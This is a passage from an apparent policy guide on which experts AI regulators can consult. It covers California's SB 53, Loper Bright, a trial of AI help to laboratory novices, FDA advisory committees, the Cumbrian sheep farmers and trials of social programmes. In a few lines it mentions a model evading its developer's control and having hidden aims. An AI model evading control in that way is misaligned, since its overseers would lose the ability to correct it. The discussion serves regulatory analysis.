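A developer's duties also depend on its revenue. An earlier draft of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for state lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The four developers below are invented. "Basic duties" apply to any frontier developer, and "full duties" apply to a large one.

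| Developer | Training compute | Revenue with affiliates | SB 53 as enacted | With a $100 million revenue line | With a 10^25 compute line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company with a mid-sized model | 4 × 10^25 | $2 billion | No duties | No duties | Full duties |
| Fast-growing start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | Basic duties | Full duties | Basic duties |
| Small laboratory with a rich parent company | 2 × 10^26 | $3 billion, of which $40 million is its own | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
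| Non-profit laboratory | 4 × 10^25 | $20 million | No duties | No duties | Basic duties |

Because the law bases a company's duties on what it earned in the previous calendar year, full duties can start late. If the start-up earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, it would first have full duties in 2028. In an industry that grows this fast, several generations of models could come out during the delay.

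Changing the harm threshold changes which risks companies have to assess, but not which companies have duties. Under the final law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the threshold as 100 people, so an attack that would seriously injure 80 people falls under the final law but not under that draft.

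The wording around the damage threshold can matter more than the number itself. If criminals used a model in 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, the losses would reach $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. An attack on a hospital network in which a hacker directed the model at each step would probably meet none of these conditions, however many patients died. A security specialist who worries mainly about human criminals might not realize this from a summary of the law.

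A lawyer can trace these consequences, but legal training doesn't help anyone choose between 50 people and 100. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue line and narrowed the bill in other ways "to address opposition concerns". Such compromises are ordinary in politics, but a regulator in another country who copies California's numbers should know that some of them were negotiated.

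### Duties that a regulator can prove

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The start-up in the table has to publish reports and disclose incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. Another statute may provide one, and a regulator should ask its lawyers to find out before it relies on these duties.

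California's maximum penalty of $1 million, which lawmakers cut from $10 million, is small for the biggest companies. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. California's law also doesn't define a violation. If a report is 30 days late, whether a court counts one violation or thirty may matter more than whether the maximum is $1 million or $10 million.

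A large developer can also incur a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, but the Attorney General can prove a violation only if the framework makes specific commitments. A court can check whether a company ran a named biological-weapons evaluation before every release, as it had promised, but has little basis for deciding whether the company took "appropriate measures." The law lists the subjects that a framework must address but doesn't prescribe standards for them, so a cautious company lawyer will prefer the vaguer promise.

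The definition of a critical safety incident has a more surprising gap. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground until somebody was hurt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the deliberate changes to the bill, saying that lawmakers limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. A security engineer could have told them that they were giving up time to respond before the harm happened.

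### Legal power after *Loper Bright*

SB 53 sets its thresholds in the statute, so nobody can argue that an agency lacked the power to choose 10^26 training operations. The disadvantage is that only the Legislature can change the figure. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the Legislature every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company meets a definition, so it needs hardware specialists as well as lawyers.

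Many statutes use a general phrase and leave an agency to work out what it means. That became riskier for federal agencies after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises et al. v. Raimondo, Secretary of Commerce, et al* (2024). According to ELR's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), commercial fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made them pay for observers, arguing that the fisheries statute didn't authorise the agency to charge them.

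Since a 1984 case called *Chevron*, courts had handled such disputes in two steps. A judge first asked whether the statute was clear. If it wasn't, the judge had to accept any permissible interpretation by the agency, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. In *Loper Bright* the Court overruled *Chevron*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that the majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies operate, under which a reviewing court decides "all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find the best reading themselves and can't defer to an agency just because the statute is ambiguous.

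Suppose Congress requires developers of "frontier AI models" to report their safety tests but doesn't define the phrase. On the advice of compute specialists, an agency decides that it covers every model above 10^26 operations, including models adapted from another company's. Before 2024, a judge who found the phrase ambiguous would have asked only whether the agency's reading was reasonable, and the specialists' advice would have helped show that it was. Now the judge decides whether the phrase includes adapted models. The specialists may persuade the judge, but the judge no longer defers to the agency on what the phrase means.

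Courts still defer more to an agency's factual findings and policy choices than to its reading of the law. Congress can also explicitly leave a choice to the agency, for example by writing that the law covers models above "a compute threshold that the agency shall set". A court would then check that the agency had stayed within that power and reasoned properly, and evidence that compute predicts ability would be important in defending the threshold.

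Before issuing a rule, an agency that relies on technical advisers should have its lawyers review the advice and separate claims about models from claims about what the statute means. The advisers should put their data and methods in writing by then, because a court will normally judge the rule on the record the agency had when it made the rule. Lawyers are also useful earlier, when Congress is still drafting the statute and can explicitly grant the agency discretion.

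Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by two colleagues, according to *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. She thought, for example, that an agency's scientists could decide better than judges when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a drug statute. The majority replied that courts have long dealt with technical statutes, with help from the parties and from outside briefs. Kagan's worry seems stronger for AI than for proteins, since the meaning of "frontier" changes within a year or two and a court's reading may last much longer. But the ruling does make it harder for an adviser's policy preference to become law as a technical interpretation.

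*Loper Bright* applies to federal agencies. It doesn't settle how California's courts will read SB 53, and it has no force in the EU.

Lawyers also have to predict what other legal challenges a law might face. SB 53 provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, and that the law does not apply where federal law overrides it. Another likely ground for a challenge is free speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to publish opinions about catastrophic risk. California could answer that a company's description of how it tests its product is factual. Both arguments are serious, so regulators should be wary of a lawyer who is certain how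 a court would rule on either.

### Three kinds of lawyer

Elissa Strome, who led Canada's AI research strategy, told a parliamentary committee that legal scholars would be important advisers alongside scientific researchers, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. She is right, but a regulator that consults only scholars will miss much of what other lawyers have seen.

Academic lawyers have mostly seen arguments succeed or fail in published judgments. Regulators can ask them whether a legal power is broad enough, or how another country worded a similar duty and how its courts applied it. They see much less of the disputes that companies settle privately, or of the rules that people quietly ignore.

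Practising regulatory lawyers have seen how companies respond to rules. They know which definitions their clients could avoid by changing how they operate and how much staff time compliance takes, and they would quickly notice that SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. But they seldom learn why an agency dropped a case, and many have clients with a stake in the advice they give regulators.

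Former enforcement officials have seen cases collapse because a record was missing, a deadline had passed or an expert witness did badly under cross-examination. If a law required AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, these officials would ask who in the Attorney General's office can read a training log and how the office would get it. Their experience usually comes from older industries such as finance or medicines, and they may favour broad powers because they remember lacking them.

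If a regulator can afford only one of the three, the choice should depend on the stage of the work. A scholar is most useful while the legal basis is in doubt, a practitioner once there is a draft to check for gaps, and a former enforcer before the reporting duties and penalties are set.

### Legal scholarship as a guide to effects

Lawyers of all three kinds also get asked what a rule will achieve, but a law degree prepares them poorly to answer. Epstein and King (2002) made this criticism of legal academics in *The Rules of Inference*. They read all 231 articles with "empirical" in the title that American law reviews published between 1990 and 2000. Every one broke at least one rule for drawing conclusions from evidence. These rules include testing rival explanations, explaining how the cases were chosen, and giving enough detail for others to repeat the study.

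They blame much of this on training. Scientists learn to look for evidence against a hypothesis they favour, while lawyers learn to gather everything that helps a client and draw attention away from the rest. That is proper in court, but it produces unreliable research when used to defend a theory about how the world works.

In 1973 the US Supreme Court allowed six-person juries in federal civil cases, citing three studies as "convincing empirical evidence" that six jurors decide no differently from twelve. In one of those studies, students acting as jurors watched a recorded trial. The trial was so lopsided that none of the 16 juries found for the plaintiff, so the study couldn't show whether jury size affects verdicts.

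The survey has weaknesses. It is easy to break "at least one" rule, and Epstein and King didn't count the errors or grade their severity, so a reader can't tell minor errors from fatal ones. The survey is also more than twenty years old, though *Foreword* (Epstein, Friedman and Stone, 2015) later found that constitutional scholars rarely used quantitative methods to test their theories.

Goldsmith and Vermeule, two law professors at the University of Chicago, replied in the same volume of the law review with *Empirical Methodology and Legal Scholarship*. They argue that much legal scholarship makes no empirical claim. It reconciles conflicting precedents, works out the logic of a statute or argues for a better reading. They cite an article arguing that the US Constitution's ban on slavery also covers child abuse. Tallying politicians' statements from the 1860s wouldn't refute the article,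 because it proposes how judges should read the text. They do concede that some legal writing is careless or even deceptive about facts.

They also defend imperfect studies by arguing that courts and agencies have to decide by a certain date, and a rough study may be better than none. That is often true, and AI regulators will rely on many rough studies. But it's a poor defence of the student jury experiment, which would probably have found no difference whether or not one existed, and so could make regulators more confident without giving them any information.

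A legal memo can contain both claims that lawyers are qualified to settle and claims that need outside evidence. An official can tell them apart by asking what would make each claim false. If a claim depends on the legal text, precedent or the limits of an agency's powers, it falls within legal expertise and a second lawyer can check it. Examples include the meaning of "frontier developer" and Andrš's argument about whether the EU's AI Act reaches models that a company never releases. Outside evidence is needed for claims about how people behave, such as that publishing frameworks makes developers more careful, that a $1 million penalty deters them, or that the $500 million threshold protects start-ups.

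Predicting how a court will rule requires both knowledge of the available legal arguments and evidence about how judges vote. Theodore Ruger, Pauline Kim and colleagues (2004) compared legal experts' predictions with those of a simple statistical model for the Supreme Court's 2002 term. The model predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly and the experts 59%. A regulator should ask a lawyer for the probability that courts will uphold a rule, not just an opinion that it is "defensible", and should have another lawyer write the strongest case against it.

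Vermeule and another law professor, Eric Posner, later made a different complaint. According to Barzun's *Getting Substantive*, they argued that many legal scholars make inconsistent assumptions about what motivates officials. A scholar might, for example, blame weak enforcement on officials who want to please industry and then propose giving the same officials more discretion. A good question for any legal adviser is whether a proposed rule would still work if officials behaved as they did in the adviser's own account of the problem.

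Some evidence about SB 53's effects should soon be available. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized yearly figures on safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. A rise in reported incidents could mean that models had become more dangerous or companies more honest. To tell which, the state would need someone trained in causal inference and, preferably, figures from before the law took effect, which no one was required to collect.

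## What to ask specialists in the affected fields, and the people affected

California's incident figures will record harm that has already happened. A regulator who wants to judge beforehand whether a model could cause harm has to ask people who know the field where the harm would occur. AI models now beat experts on some written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement that people mostly learn through practice. Someone who has trained laboratory beginners knows where they usually fail, and whether advice from a chatbot would help there.

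### A trial of AI help in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

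Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, who had no AI. Too few people succeeded in either group to rule out that AI made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is 6.6%, the success rate with AI could be between 1.6% and 17%.

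After the main comparison, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and a larger share of them completed the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A modest benefit seems the most likely reading, though an unplanned analysis deserves less weight than a planned one.

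The laboratory study also found obstacles that a written test would have missed. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as people without it, because the models frequently gave wrong answers. Experts write the questions in standard tests in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

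Designing such a trial requires people who know what counts as success in a laboratory and how to measure it. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security also advised on the design and decided whether the results were safe to publish.

Experts did much worse at predicting the result. In a survey, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The researchers had planned for even higher rates, so the trial turned out too small, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A regulator should therefore ask a virologist how to test a model's effect and what a given test leaves out, but should treat the virologist's forecast of that effect as a guess until someone has run the test.

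### Why the trial doesn't settle the risk from newer models

OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to the participants only about two weeks before the study ended, and they did most of their work with older models. A regulator acting in late 2026 has to judge models released a year or more later. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for the model to examine. More practised users might have got more help from the same models.

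The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists. They can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, so a model that barely helps a beginner could still help them a lot. A regulator should ask separately about novices and about skilled, well-funded groups, since evidence about one doesn't apply to the other.

Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be elsewhere. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they divided the work into separate tasks that nobody had to combine. A virologist can say which of these differences matters most, and an AI evaluator can say whether newer models still make the mistakes that held the participants back. But their judgement can't replace a new trial, and the results of this one were published six months after the laboratory work ended. A regulator that wants timely evidence needs a team and a protocol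 ready when an important model comes out.

### How the FDA consults medical specialists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, routinely consults specialists. In November 2024 its new Digital Health Advisory Committee met for two days to discuss devices that use generative AI. Ami Bhatt, a cardiologist, chaired it, and the members included Peter Elkin, a physician who specialises in medical information systems. Industry and consumer organisations also have representatives on the committee, according to *Paranoid Android*, a bulletin from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. The members heard from outside researchers and held a public hearing before they answered the FDA's questions.

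The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence a company should supply before selling such a device, what new risks the technology creates and how to control them, and how to monitor devices in use. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) gives the committee's answers. The committee told the FDA to ask companies about the device's intended use and setting, the data behind it, how often it produces false information, and how well it works for different groups of patients. It wanted companies to propose a monitoring plan before selling a device, and it discussed a limited release before a large one.

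Many of these devices rely on another company's general-purpose model, and the committee acknowledged that the device maker may know little about that model's training data. It suggested that companies supply what information they can and find ways to reduce the remaining uncertainty. It also called for new tools to evaluate the underlying models. The AI Office can question the model's developer, so it may be better placed than a medical regulator to get the missing information.

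Medical specialists noticed problems that a general AI evaluator might have missed. The FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) record that Pranav Rajpurkar, a researcher who builds AI for medical scans, told the committee that common measures of text quality don't capture medical context. Those measures score a draft report by how closely it resembles an expert's, so a draft that dropped the word "no" before "fracture" could score well while reversing the diagnosis. Elkin was concerned that, because normal anatomy varies with age and ancestry, a model trained on too narrow a group might misclassify a healthy patient's scan as diseased.

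The advice is better on what to measure than on how well a device has to perform. The summary sets no maximum error rate, and could hardly have set one, because one set of questions covered every kind of generative AI device. The committee also called trained human oversight essential, but warned that human-like output could make people rely on a device too much. If both are true, regulators shouldn't give a company credit for having a doctor check the output until someone has measured how many errors doctors catch.

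Officials should also look beyond the summary, which mostly reports what the committee "generally agreed". *Generative AI* (Craven, 2024), a trade-press report on the first day, describes members and stakeholders as sometimes disagreeing over the FDA's role.

A year later the FDA asked the committee about a narrower subject, generative AI devices for psychiatric conditions. Members then raised much more specific concerns, such as the difficulty of monitoring suicidal thoughts and the possible effects of long-term use, according to ICT&Health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025). But FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Bhatt told them the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. People can turn to an ordinary chatbot for the same kind of help, so the limits of the agency's remit may have kept its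 specialists from considering a large part of the problem. A regulator's lawyers should tell it when its remit restricts its specialists in this way.

### Sociotechnical expertise

An AI device can pass its tests and still do harm in a hospital where nobody has time to check its output. Oduro and Kneese (2024) make this argument about AI in general in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a brief from the New York research institute Data & Society. They argue that technical assessments alone are insufficient because a system's benefits and harms also depend on social habits, the setting, and who designed and operates it. Data & Society's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* explains "sociotechnical" as viewing society and technology together as one system.

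That definition is too broad to help an official decide whom to call. The useful people are usually sociologists, anthropologists and others who have watched people use a technology at work. Suppose a welfare agency buys software that flags suspicious claims. An evaluator can measure how many flagged claims are fraudulent. A researcher who spends a month with the caseworkers may find that they never overrule the software, because they would then have to fill in an extra form and explain themselves to a manager. The official would then know that the "human review" in the agency's safety plan doesn't happen.

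Data & Society employs researchers of this kind, so it has an interest in governments wanting more of them, just as Reuel and colleagues had an interest in recommending technical staff. The laboratory trial gives the argument some independent support. Models that did well on written tests helped beginners much less than experts had forecast, probably in part because of how the beginners used them.

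In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) say that researchers can't get such findings into policy just by rewriting them in plainer language. They argue from two case studies that lasting relationships with policymakers matter more. Two cases can't show how often that works, but it is plausible because observing a workplace takes months. An agency that first contacts a sociologist during the final consultation on a rule will get an opinion but no new evidence.

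### What the sheep farmers knew

People without scientific credentials can also know things that a regulator needs. The standard example comes from Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, a 1992 study of hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. Rain had brought down radioactive caesium there after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. On 20 June 1986, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and its scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks.

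*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains where the three weeks came from. Samples of Cumbrian lamb in May contained 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and the legal limit was 1,000. The amount of caesium in a lamb halves about every 12 days, so after 21 days the level should have been 1,500 × (1/2)^(21/12), or about 450.

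The scientists' arithmetic was right, but they had assumed that the lambs would take in no more caesium. They had relied on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium. The hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the lambs kept eating it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. It lifted the last restrictions in June 2012, after 26 years.

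The farmers knew how a hill farm works. When scientists advised them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley grass until caesium levels fell, the farmers could see that the flocks would strip it within days and leave too little for the following year's breeding. The scientists also fenced sheep in on treated plots to test a mineral that they hoped would bind the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hillside would lose condition behind fences and spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

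Asking the farmers wouldn't have corrected the three-week forecast, though, because they weren't experts on how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists who were experts told Wynne's team that they had warned the government at the time, but that physical scientists dominated the official advice. Wynne calls the question of who knew what "extremely complex". If the ecologists were right, the government had chosen the wrong scientists as well as neglecting the farmers.

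Wynne relied on in-depth interviews in one area and didn't count how many farmers held each view. Some of their views were better supported than others. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site. Scientists firmly denied this, but later accepted that only about half came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. The farmers were partly right, but much of their suspicion rested on the site's history of secrecy, which gave them good reason to doubt official reassurances but was weak evidence of where the caesium came from.

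Relations improved when the farmers began helping to take the measurements and discussing the results. In 1997 scientists discussed alternatives to the restrictions with them, and learned that several wouldn't work on a large scale or would damage upland lamb's reputation as a natural product. But the restrictions stayed in place for another 15 years. Nisbet, who took part in the 1997 work, thinks a broader approach to risk was fundamental to ending them. The food regulator stopped relying on the fixed limit alone, estimated the radiation dose consumers would receive, and found it very low.

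### When experience counts as expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans argued that the farmers in Wynne's study were a small group of specialists without certificates. This was a reply to the many people who saw the farmers as ordinary members of the public and took the study as proof that the public has scientific expertise. On Collins and Evans's view, long experience of a particular activity can make someone an expert on it, but merely being a citizen or being affected by a decision can't.

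Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to separate expertise from the rights of people affected. Suppose a group of London financiers had bought the farms just before the disaster and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then have had the stake in what happened to the sheep, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge. A regulator could hear from the financiers through a solicitor, but to learn how sheep behave behind a fence, it would have to talk to someone who has kept sheep.

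They also describe a case where inviting the public to judge the evidence made things worse. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told viewers that nothing would convince them if this didn't. Other experts pointed out that the organisers had removed the rails beyond the point of impact and the wheels from the flask's wagon, and that leaving either in place could have made the crash more damaging. Viewers had no way of knowing that these details mattered.

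They go too far in crediting the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland, since Wynne found that hardly anyone had monitored caesium on the high hills before 1986. The farmers' expertise was in sheep and grazing, which was enough to improve the experiments. The right specialists are also easier to identify in hindsight. The government's scientists in Cumbria didn't recognise that the farmers had expertise of their own.

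Collins and Evans offer a sensible remedy, which is for just one side to learn to talk competently about the other's work. They think the scientists should have done this. Otherwise, the farmers needed an intermediary who understood both sides. American AIDS activists learned the language of the science themselves in the 1980s and 1990s, and then gained a say in clinical trials.

People with practical experience of AI include nurses who use diagnostic software, caseworkers who handle AI recommendations, and moderators who review what chatbots produce. A regulator can show them a planned test or safeguard and ask what would go wrong with it on an ordinary working day. Someone wrongly refused a loan or a benefit by an AI system can describe how the appeal went, often better than the agency can. But one person's case can't show how often the system is wrong, and a nurse's experience doesn't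 help her tell whether a model has hidden aims.

### What a citizens' panel can add

Elected officials must decide how much risk is acceptable, but they learn little from an election about, say, how many false alarms people would accept to avoid one missed danger. A citizens' panel can help. The organisers choose a small group to resemble the population, ideally by lottery, and pay its members to question experts and debate for several days before voting on a specific question.

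In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) reported on two such panels in the UK, each with 18 people, which met for five days. Britain's data-protection regulator helped commission them while preparing guidance on how organisations should explain decisions made with AI. The panels compared imaginary systems, ranging from the most accurate, which gave no explanation, to the least accurate, which gave a full one. They preferred accuracy for medical uses, such as diagnosing a stroke. For uses such as choosing job applicants, they valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy, partly because it helps people find bias and rejected applicants do better next time.

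This is useful to a regulator because professionals had often assumed that patients would insist on explanations. An engineer can say how much accuracy a system loses when it has to be explainable, but has no special insight into whether the explanation is worth that loss.

Thirty-six people are too few to measure national opinion, though, and people who agree to give up five days may differ from those who decline. The organisers also assumed that accuracy and explanation conflict, which some computer scientists dispute. A wrong stroke diagnosis is much easier to imagine than a tiny chance of a catastrophe, so a panel's answers about the most capable models may be less stable.

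A regulator could check whether a panel's answers reflect a settled public view by putting the same question to two panels with different briefings and expert witnesses. It might ask how many harmless models they would subject to extra duties to avoid missing one dangerous model. If one panel says five and the other says fifty, the answers probably reflect the briefings more than any settled view.

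## How much to expect from academic research as a guide to social reform

Even if both panels gave the same answer, the regulator would still have to choose a rule. Whether the rule makes anyone safer depends on how companies, users and criminals respond to it, and officials often ask academics to predict those responses. Several well-known thinkers have argued that academics can't do this reliably, and trials of social programmes provide considerable evidence for their view.

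### Arguments from Hayek to Friedman

The best-known argument is in Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek, an economist, argued that running an economy well takes knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship has an empty hold. In his view, this knowledge is scattered among millions of people, changes constantly, and disappears when officials compress it into statistics. He concluded that no central body can collect it in time to use it, so most decisions should stay with the people on the spot, who can coordinate through prices. If tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises and its users economise without having to know why.

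Hayek accepted that "suitably chosen experts" might have the best scientific knowledge, but said this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. He was arguing against central planning of a whole economy, and his argument is weaker when an AI product endangers people who never bought it, because its price doesn't include the cost of an attack on them unless the law makes somebody pay. His argument still gives a regulator reason to expect that a company's engineers know things about their model that no outside panel will learn from summary figures.

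In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of a society, because it depends strongly on new knowledge and nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover later. He also argued that governments should reform piecemeal and compare the results with what they expected. Every reform has unintended effects, and reformers can correct them only if they can tell which measure caused which effect. Rebuilding a whole society changes too much at once for them to tell. Popper still thought social science was useful, particularly for finding out what a government can't have at the same time, such as tariffs on food and a lower cost of living.

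Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) by looking at the practical limits on officials' work. In the textbook method, officials rank their aims, list every option and trace all the consequences. Nobody has the time or information to do this for a complex problem. People who disagree about aims can't agree on a ranking either, though they may still agree on a particular measure. So Lindblom advised officials to compare a few options close to existing policy, choose one, expect it to be partly wrong, and try again. Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, objected in 1964 that this works only if current policy is tolerable and if the problems, and the means of dealing with them, stay much the same. AI changes too fast to meet that last condition easily.

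In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that governments have to simplify a society to administer it, and that schemes imposed from above tend to fail because they leave out practical knowledge they can't work without, which people gain by doing things. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first crop was excellent, but later ones grew poorly, partly because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth that kept the soil fertile. The fenced sheep in Cumbria were a small case of the same mistake. The worst disasters Scott describes also required an authoritarian government and a public too weak to resist it, so working courts and open consultations reduce the danger.

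The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman made the broadest argument in *Power Without Knowledge* (2019). To solve a social problem by policy, one has to predict how people will respond, which depends on how they interpret their situation. Their interpretations differ in ways that experts can't observe directly, so Friedman concluded that experts' predictions of behaviour are generally unreliable, except where people happen to think alike.

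Philip Tetlock's findings on political experts' forecasts give Friedman's argument some support, but Friedman relies mainly on general considerations, and how often experts fail has to be measured. Insurers can't predict which drivers will crash, yet they predict the number of claims well enough to stay in business. Friedman's argument is most convincing for new measures, because nobody has a long record of results from which to predict their effects.

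None of these arguments makes inaction safe. A minister who declines to regulate is also relying on a prediction that companies will take enough care without a rule. Popper's and Lindblom's method of trial and error works only if society can survive the errors. It can survive a badly designed form for reporting incidents, but it may not survive a model that helps someone start a pandemic.

### What the trials found

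The sociologist Peter Rossi stated this pessimism as a testable claim. His "Iron Law of Evaluation" (1987) holds that any assessment of a large social programme should be expected to find zero net impact. He also proposed a "Zinc Law", that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated, because nobody pays to test a programme that obviously works. That is a reason not to apply the Iron Law to every programme a government runs.

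Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia's law school, gave the modern version in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023). Her subject is randomised trials in criminal justice, which assign people or places by lottery to a programme or a comparison group, so that a later difference between the groups probably comes from the programme.

For her overall count she used a 2006 survey by the criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh. They had looked for every trial from the previous fifty years that was reported in English, had at least 100 participants and measured offending. The 122 they found tested programmes such as counselling, job training, boot camps and intensive probation. In 29 trials (24%) the programme had a statistically significant effect in the desired direction. In 77 (63%), including those 29, the estimate was in the desired direction,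 compared with the half or so expected if the programmes had no effect.

The 24% isn't the share of programmes that worked, because a trial can miss a real effect. Suppose 27% of the programmes worked, each trial of a working programme had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the other programmes did nothing. A useless programme would look significantly beneficial 2.5% of the time. About 29 of the 122 trials would then show a significant benefit and about 77 would show an effect in the intended direction, which matches the survey. The results would also fit if more programmes were mildly useful, a few were harmful, and the trials were less likely to detect effects. But researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished, so the success rate was probably lower than the published trials imply.

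Stevenson also followed the most promising programmes into later trials.

| Programme | Early result | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Arresting suspects at once after a domestic violence call (Minneapolis) | Substantially fewer repeat incidents over six months | One of six further trials found a significant benefit |
| Multisystemic Therapy for young offenders and their families | Large falls in reoffending, in four trials by the therapy's originator | Close to zero across 15 trials, after correction for unpublished results |
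| Project HOPE, which gave short, certain jail stays for breaking probation (Hawaii) | Large falls in drug use and time in jail | No detectable improvement across five other sites |
| Teaching teenagers to think before reacting (Chicago) | 45–50% fewer arrests for violent crime | Close to zero for later groups |
| City summer jobs for teenagers | 43% less violence over 16 months in Chicago | Less contact with the justice system in several cities, but no general rise in later pay |

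Governments acted on some early results before the later ones were available. Supporters of mandatory arrest laws across the United States cited the Minneapolis trial, and at least 160 places had copied Project HOPE within a few years. The disappointing Chicago result is hard to find because it appears near the back of an unpublished paper on another subject.

Stevenson infers that social forces usually push people back towards the path they were already on, and that small programmes rarely set off a chain of lasting improvements. She limits the claim to programmes of modest scope and leaves out direct effects that are obvious without a trial, such as food relieving hunger. She does not say that large reforms work better. She thinks supporters of whole-system reforms are "flying half-blind", because nobody can test such reforms in a randomised trial.

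### The replies, and what did last

The magazine Vital City and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, asked more than a dozen scholars, officials and others to respond. Vital City's *Editors' Note* to the collection reports no broad consensus on how to read the literature.

Most of the replies accept that failure is common but disagree about what follows from it. Conversable Economist's *Pushback on pessimism about randomized controlled trials* (2024) quotes Sherry Glied, who points out that fewer than 2% of the drugs academics investigate before human trials win approval. She also says most social problems are so old that earlier generations have already adopted the solutions that worked well. Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig object to the alternative of large, untested reform because they think it has even less evidence behind it.

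Aaron Chalfin, in Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, asks why a 5% or 10% improvement shouldn't count. He says that extra policing of high-crime places, better street lighting, clearing vacant lots, summer jobs and some kinds of therapy have meaningful benefits. Stevenson mentions most of these too, but describes the policing effect as small and notes that nobody has yet repeated the lighting and vacant-lot trials.

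A few effects did last. Children who moved from high-poverty to low-poverty neighbourhoods before age 13 later earned more and went to college more often, though they were arrested about as often as other children. Early trials of preschool for poor families found benefits well into adulthood, but a later reanalysis found them mainly for girls. Results from Head Start, the much larger federal programme, have been mixed.

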